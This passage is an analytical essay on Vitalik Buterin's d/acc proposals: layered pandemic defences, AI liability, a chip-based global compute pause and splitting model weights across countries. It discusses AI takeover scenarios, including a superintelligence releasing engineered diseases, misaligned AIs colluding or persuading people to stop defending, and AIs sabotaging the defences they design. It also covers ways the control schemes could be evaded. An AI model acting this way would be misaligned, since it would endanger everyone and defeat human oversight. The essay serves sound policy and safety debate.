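Buterin relies on layers of defence rather than on keeping models away from attackers. *d/acc* illustrates this with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Sewer monitors and open-source analysis of social media detect new viruses early, and filters and ventilation slow the spread. Within a day of scientists reading the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket testers recognize it from a single breath or from 15 minutes of indoor air. Within weeks, instructions are available for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make. At first most people take no action and rely on the filtered air. Later about 60% of people wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

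Buterin has already funded some defences against pandemics. He received a large amount of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, destroyed 90% of it and gave the rest to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* describes the plan that followed and quotes his hope that clean air will stop airborne disease as clean water stopped cholera. His Balvi fund gave $9.4 million to the University of Maryland for research on germicidal ultraviolet light, according to Blake's *Funding Will Pave Way for Widespread Indoor Deployment of Germicidal UV Disinfection*. It also gave $15 million to the University of California, San Diego, to study airborne pathogens and pollutants, according to BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego*. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine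 Push* reports that Balvi backed PVX-001, an open-source Covid vaccine that was heading for clinical trials in Australia in 2026.

A calculation shows why Buterin wants several layers of defence. Suppose the reproduction number is 3, meaning each infected person infects three others on average. If cleaner air cuts spread by 40%, the number falls to 1.8, and the outbreak still grows. Now suppose 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when a tester warns them, and each of them transmits 80% less. Average transmission falls by a further 48% (0.6 × 0.8), which brings the number to about 0.94. The outbreak shrinks because the number is now below 1, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

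The margin is thin, however, and modest failures use it up.

| Change to the example | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| 50% of people take the steps, not 60% | 1.08 |
| Builders have installed only half the air cleaning | 1.25 |
| The virus starts at 6, not 3 | 1.87 |

At a reproduction number of 0.94, an outbreak shrinks slowly. A thousand infected people would lead to more than 14,000 further cases before it died out, so early detection matters a great deal. The calculation also assumes that people mix evenly. If those who ignore the warnings mostly meet one another, each case among them still leads to about 1.8 more. Unlike a natural outbreak, an attack could also use a disease chosen because it gets past the defences.

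Buterin (2025) is more hopeful in a later essay, *My response to AI 2027*. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate knowledge of infection threefold and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. Common estimates put the reproduction number of measles at 12 to 18, so the claim just about holds, provided the measures reach nearly everyone and their effects do not overlap.

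### Software is a different contest

With software, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to run more operations at once, rather than from beginners. In August 2025 they judged that the best models still fell well short of expert hackers and struggled to carry out a complex attack from start to finish. Within a year OpenAI was rating GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity as well as biology, according to *BioTIER*. Data filtering is likely to work less well here than in biology, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and a developer can't remove much of it without making the model worse at the work customers want.

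The same overlap helps defenders, and Buterin expects it to help them more in the end. He concedes that a very good bug-finding tool would do great damage if only attackers had it, but if everyone has it, developers can find and fix faults before they release a program. They can also use AI for formal verification, which means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This used to be too laborious for most software. In 2026 Buterin urged developers to put the time that AI saves them into testing, formal verification and multiple independent versions of the same software, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*.

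Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI research tool's survey. The better argument is that a program contains a finite number of faults, and a fault that its developer repairs is gone. But a proof that code is correct guarantees only what the specification covers, and people often specify the wrong thing. Buterin thinks this matters less for critical systems, where the requirement is as simple as keeping intruders out. A lot of old equipment in hospitals and power stations will also run unverified code for years, and attackers can already use a public model to search it for faults. So even if defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may do well in the meantime.

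### Would defenders have advanced AI too?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the same scenario can cure cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

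Buterin does not expect humanity to win a war against an AI cleanly, but he hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. Even this requires that local authorities control their own physical security, and that the leading AI can neither hack every defence at once nor persuade people to stop defending themselves. To counter persuasion, he proposes that everyone have a personal AI that is loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the persuader. He therefore considers hostility to open models risky, because defence becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead. He adds that open release does not justify speeding up frontier AI.

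Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin about open source and the danger of a single dominant AI. But he asks where the loyal AIs would come from, since nobody in the AI 2027 ending under discussion has learned to make one. He also fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks a six-month lag may be tolerable because both factories and filters take years to build. Lukas Finnveden worries that several misaligned AIs could join forces against humanity and share the gains.

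Abram Demski makes the more basic objection that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can foresee, so showing that plagues, hacking and persuasion might each fail proves little. In the scenario, the best AIs are also allies, and people would depend on them to design the defences, which the AIs could simply do badly. Buterin's reply works only if at least one capable AI is on the defenders' side. Publishing weights gives more people capable AI but does not ensure this, because if nobody knows how to make the AI trustworthy, the extra copies are untrustworthy too.

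Other critics point out that people repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up smog after years of living with the damage, and that with superintelligence there may be only one try. This objection is weaker for human misuse of today's models, because criminals mostly use known methods and most attacks leave survivors who can learn from them. It does apply to the worst pandemics. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers it plausible that some cheap recipes for catastrophe are almost impossible to defend against, whatever else people have built. He also observes that other recipes are ruinous only in an unprepared world. For example, a virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. D/acc could prevent catastrophes of this second kind, but only if someone builds the defences in advance.

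### Who pays for defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated stopping the development of superintelligence, doubts that anyone will build such defences. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions other AIs encourage. He also noted that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. His examples show a failure of incentives more than of technology. A developer who publishes a model gets users and prestige immediately, without paying for defences such as air filters. A landlord who buys filters pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building.

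Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the Covid vaccine makers had earned ten times as much, because others would then have had a reason to prepare for the next pandemic. He also raises the idea of a safety tax on AI in response to the harm it does. Higher profits for vaccine makers are hard to reconcile with Buterin's wish for open-source vaccines.

Buterin's answer is to fund public goods better. Under quadratic funding, an earlier method he helped develop, many small donations count for more than one large one, but projects must campaign for attention and obscure ones get nothing. Under deep funding, his newer proposal, each juror answers a few narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and by how much. He prefers comparisons because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, participants offered about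 $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the method pays out according to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

This may be a good way to divide a budget, but it doesn't raise the money. Balvi's grants are large for university research but tiny compared with the cost of installing air filtration in the world's schools, offices and hospitals and replacing the filters for decades. Governments and building owners would have to pay most of that cost. Buterin would like to make owners of insecure equipment liable when an AI hijacks it, which would give them a reason to buy more secure computers but wouldn't encourage them to install air filtration.

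## How Buterin would slow dangerous AI

Defences take years to build even with funding, and superintelligence may arrive first. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. AI safety researchers told him that if people had half a century to prepare, they could concentrate on building good things. But if AI matches humans in about three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, someone also has to slow the dangerous work, which means strict rules that upset powerful people.

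In *d/acc* Buterin asked which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He prefers to make people pay for the damage their AI causes. If that is too weak, he would build a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two. The question was more pressing by November 2026. Buterin noted that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years, and that some people expected AI capable of destroying the world in less than three more years.

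### Two cautions about regulation

Buterin's first caution comes from SB-1047, a California bill of 2024. It would have required safety measures before the release of any model that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, because even Llama 3, Meta's large open-weight model, probably fell below the threshold. He objected that the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model, V3, for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 moved much of the cost from training to use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB-53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.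 Buterin's objection also applies to SB-53, because it still defines frontier models by how much computation their training uses.

Buterin's second caution is that a government that passes a safety law will normally exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligence, and he points to the past half-century of biological research as evidence that they will do frightening things and make mistakes.

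### Who should pay for the damage

Liability avoids the first problem, because a court can consider the harm without asking how much the model cost to train. It does not solve the second. Buterin considers four groups that the law could hold responsible.

Buterin thinks liability suits users best, since they decide what the AI does. A user who must pay for damage will be wary of an agent that acts on its own. She will want a tool that keeps responding to her wishes, which Buterin compares to a mecha suit, the piloted robot of Japanese science fiction. Liability for users also gives companies less reason to keep models closed, demand identity documents or shut out whole regions. The usual objection is that many users are anonymous or have little money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer can pay, and that developers would compete to offer such customers products that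 reduce their risk of being sued. But he accepts that someone with enough money to cover a large loss needs a reason to be careful.

Developers usually have that money, and so do deployers, the companies that run models for others. Liability gives a deployer a reason to screen requests and a developer a reason to test a model before release. Both rules work less well for open weights, because when someone runs a model at home, there is no deployer and the developer can no longer supervise the model. Buterin considers this manageable. He expects the most powerful models to be closed, and if they turn out to be open, he thinks deployer liability will do little good but also little harm.

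The last group is the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over. Liability would give them the same reason to secure it whether the attacker used an open model or a closed one, even if nobody could find the attacker or sue the developer. But the owner is also a victim, and a small clinic may be unable to replace old machines. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out.

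Liability works poorly for the disasters that worry Buterin most. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Even when people survive, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $10 trillion in damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident.

### A tax on control

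Buterin's general principle for such rules is a "tax" on control. Under it, people may build things they do not control, but if they control what they build, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes", meaning those of the legal system. A company that runs its own model would have to use some of its control to prevent harm, while a developer that publishes the weights would have fewer obligations because it has given up that control.

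This is sensible if the main danger is concentrated power, since the duty grows with the power. If the danger is misuse, it rewards developers for giving up the means of preventing it. A company could avoid expensive duties by publishing its model. Lawmakers could close this gap by holding developers responsible for publishing a model, at least when the misuse was foreseeable. Buterin accepts some developer liability, which is compatible with this approach, but the tax by itself favours open release.

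In *An open letter to Dario*, addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Gold (2026) goes much further. He proposes requiring companies to publish, on the day of release, the weights of any model they offer to the public, and argues that this would slow AI down. It plausibly would, because a company that gives away its best model will struggle to recover the cost of training it. But Gold exempts internal and research models, so a lab could keep its strongest system private and use it to build the next one. The rule would then slow sales more than research and leave the public less informed.

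### How far behind open models are

Buterin's case for deployer liability depends on the strongest models staying closed. In late 2026 they are still closed, but their lead is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The Epoch Capabilities Index comparison mentioned earlier put the same Kimi model about six months behind, so the choice of test can double the measured gap.

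The gap for hacking is at the longer end. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that in July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months.

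Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a group that evaluates AI, to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of about 4.4 months. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though one strong closed release could change that forecast.

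These measurements cover the companies' released models. The forum user danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that the labs' internal systems are far ahead of open-weight models and that the gap is probably widening. If so, Buterin's expectation is correct for the systems most likely to lead to superintelligence.

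The gap between closed and open models is less reassuring about misuse. An ability that first appears in a closed model, whose deployer can be held liable, will probably be available three to seven months later in an open model that people can run without a deployer. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and American or European courts may struggle to make their developers pay. Liability for owners of hijacked equipment depends less on the gap than the rest of the scheme does.

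### How the soft pause would work

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of effort in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent effort. Simpler ways to prepare for such a pause include registering AI hardware and verifying its location, while his more advanced version relies on cryptography.

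1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, decide whether to sign a permission for that week. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.
3. The hardware's operator goes online and fetches the signatures, and the trusted chip checks them. With all three, the hardware runs for another week. With two or fewer, it stops.

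The hardware needs a signature from every body, so any one of them can shut down all of it by withholding its own. The signatures are not tied to particular devices, so the bodies cannot shut down one device or one country's hardware without shutting down the rest. They might still conspire to withhold the signatures from the public and pass them secretly to a favourite. Buterin's optional additional requirement would prevent this by making the hardware run only with a zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had also published the signatures on a blockchain, where everyone could copy them.

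The switch stops all the hardware that has the chip, rather than a chosen share of it, and leaves the 1 to 10% of computing power that runs outside the scheme, such as laptops. Buterin thinks a cut of this size could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle against a runaway AI. He also expects a rule about hardware to stay useful longer than one about training costs, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations.

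If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace, cutting it to one tenth would undo about 2.5 years of growth (log 10 / log 2.5), and cutting it to one hundredth would undo about 5 years. The growth rate also determines how long the scheme takes to become effective, because existing hardware lacks the chip and becomes a small share of the total only as new hardware is added.

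| Size of the cut | Growth undone | Wait until enough hardware has the chip | Jump in running hardware after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | about 60-fold |
| 99% | 5 years | 5 years | about 600-fold |

The wait is awkward for a proposal made in response to people who expect superintelligence within six years. If every new industrial chip had included the component from January 2025, when Buterin described it, the switch could have cut computing power by 90% by about the middle of 2027. An earlier pause would have to rely on registration and inspectors.

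The last column assumes that factories keep building during the pause and that everything restarts at once. The bodies could make the restart more gradual by signing for only one week in ten at first, then more often. A 90% cut also wouldn't return AI to where it was 2.5 years earlier, because researchers would keep the better algorithms found since then.

### Who could abuse or evade it

A global switch is a central power, which d/acc is supposed to avoid. Buterin answers that the power is narrow, because the bodies can stop computation but not direct it, and that the capability burdens developers little until someone uses it. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. He contrasts the scheme with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive advantage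 and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. He thinks any limits should apply to everyone equally.

The reply works well against favouritism but less well against blackmail or a body simply failing to sign. One body could threaten to halt the world's data centres to win an unrelated dispute. Even honest bodies would have to be extremely dependable. If each had a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 79%. If the weekly chance were one in 10,000, it would be about 1.5%.

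Owners might also tamper with the chips. Trusted hardware already exists and is spreading. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can sign certificates stating which code is running, so that customers can check a machine before sending it a private prompt. OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a system. But a provider of private computing wants its customers to trust the certificates, whereas the owner of a paused data centre would want to defeat the chip, would have physical access to it, and might be a government. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would catch large-scale tampering more readily than a few altered machines.

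Anyone who could forge all three signatures could cancel a pause, so a chip meant to last for years would need quantum-resistant cryptography from the start.

A country could avoid the need to tamper with chips by making its own without the component. Buterin's target tolerates some leakage, and 5% of the world's computing power spread over millions of laptops would threaten nobody, but if one military has that 5% in a single complex while everyone else's machines are off, the pause has given it the kind of lead that Buterin fears. He argues that exemptions are harder to grant under a technical shutdown than under a legal one, because permission for one device is permission for all. This is true of hardware inside the scheme, but governments could still exempt their militaries by buying hardware outside it.

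Without the consent of the main chip-making states, the switch could do more harm than good. danielms points to a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would pause advanced AI development, but an American law can't bind China. An international agreement would need ways to detect cheating. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this are not ready. A treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen while outsiders verified their compliance.

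Such verification could also address a weakness of Buterin's switch, which would restrict computing power for a vaccine search as well as for training a superintelligence. A soft pause is meant to give defenders more time, but it would also take away most of the computing power they need in that time. If inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing, a treaty could stop work on superintelligence and still permit work such as vaccine research.

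People could also keep running released weights on consumer machines during the pause. Buterin himself runs an open model from Alibaba on a laptop at up to 90 tokens a second, according to LeoDex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models*. The pause would still restrict larger open models that need specialized hardware, and danielms argues that smaller labs can't use open weights to start a cycle of self-improvement because the research needs too much computing power. But the pause would barely affect a criminal who needs only a modest model.

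Buterin concedes that liability and the hardware switch are both flawed and calls them stopgaps. He says a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. A two-year pause would therefore only postpone the problem unless better defences were in place by the end of it.

### The transparent sandbox

The soft pause restricts hardware and treats every model alike. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin asks how he would pursue safety if his ethics were the same but he were more confident that superintelligence is coming and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports that he separately suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of them.

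One way to do this would be to split a language model's layers, which process text in sequence, among three countries, each holding a third. Every request would have to pass through all three, and any of them could refuse to take part. This would be slow, because a model that writes one token at a time would need a full circuit of the three sites for each token. Light in optical fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's circumference. If the circuit were that long, a single conversation could run at no more than about five tokens a second, far slower than the model on Buterin's laptop, though the sites could handle many conversations at once.

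Releasing a model openly and splitting it among several holders both prevent one company from monopolizing it. Open release gives everyone a complete copy. Only a split lets someone stop misuse, because nobody has a complete copy and the holders can still refuse requests, repair faults or switch the model off together. But people who want to use the model need the holders' permission, and a small club of governments might exclude the same countries that a private monopoly would.

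Splitting the weights also comes late in a model's life, so whoever trained the model probably had all its weights in one place and could have kept a copy, unless the training itself was divided or closely inspected. The holders of the pieces could secretly recombine them. Outsiders with access to the model's answers could use them to train a rival by distillation, which the holders could not switch off.
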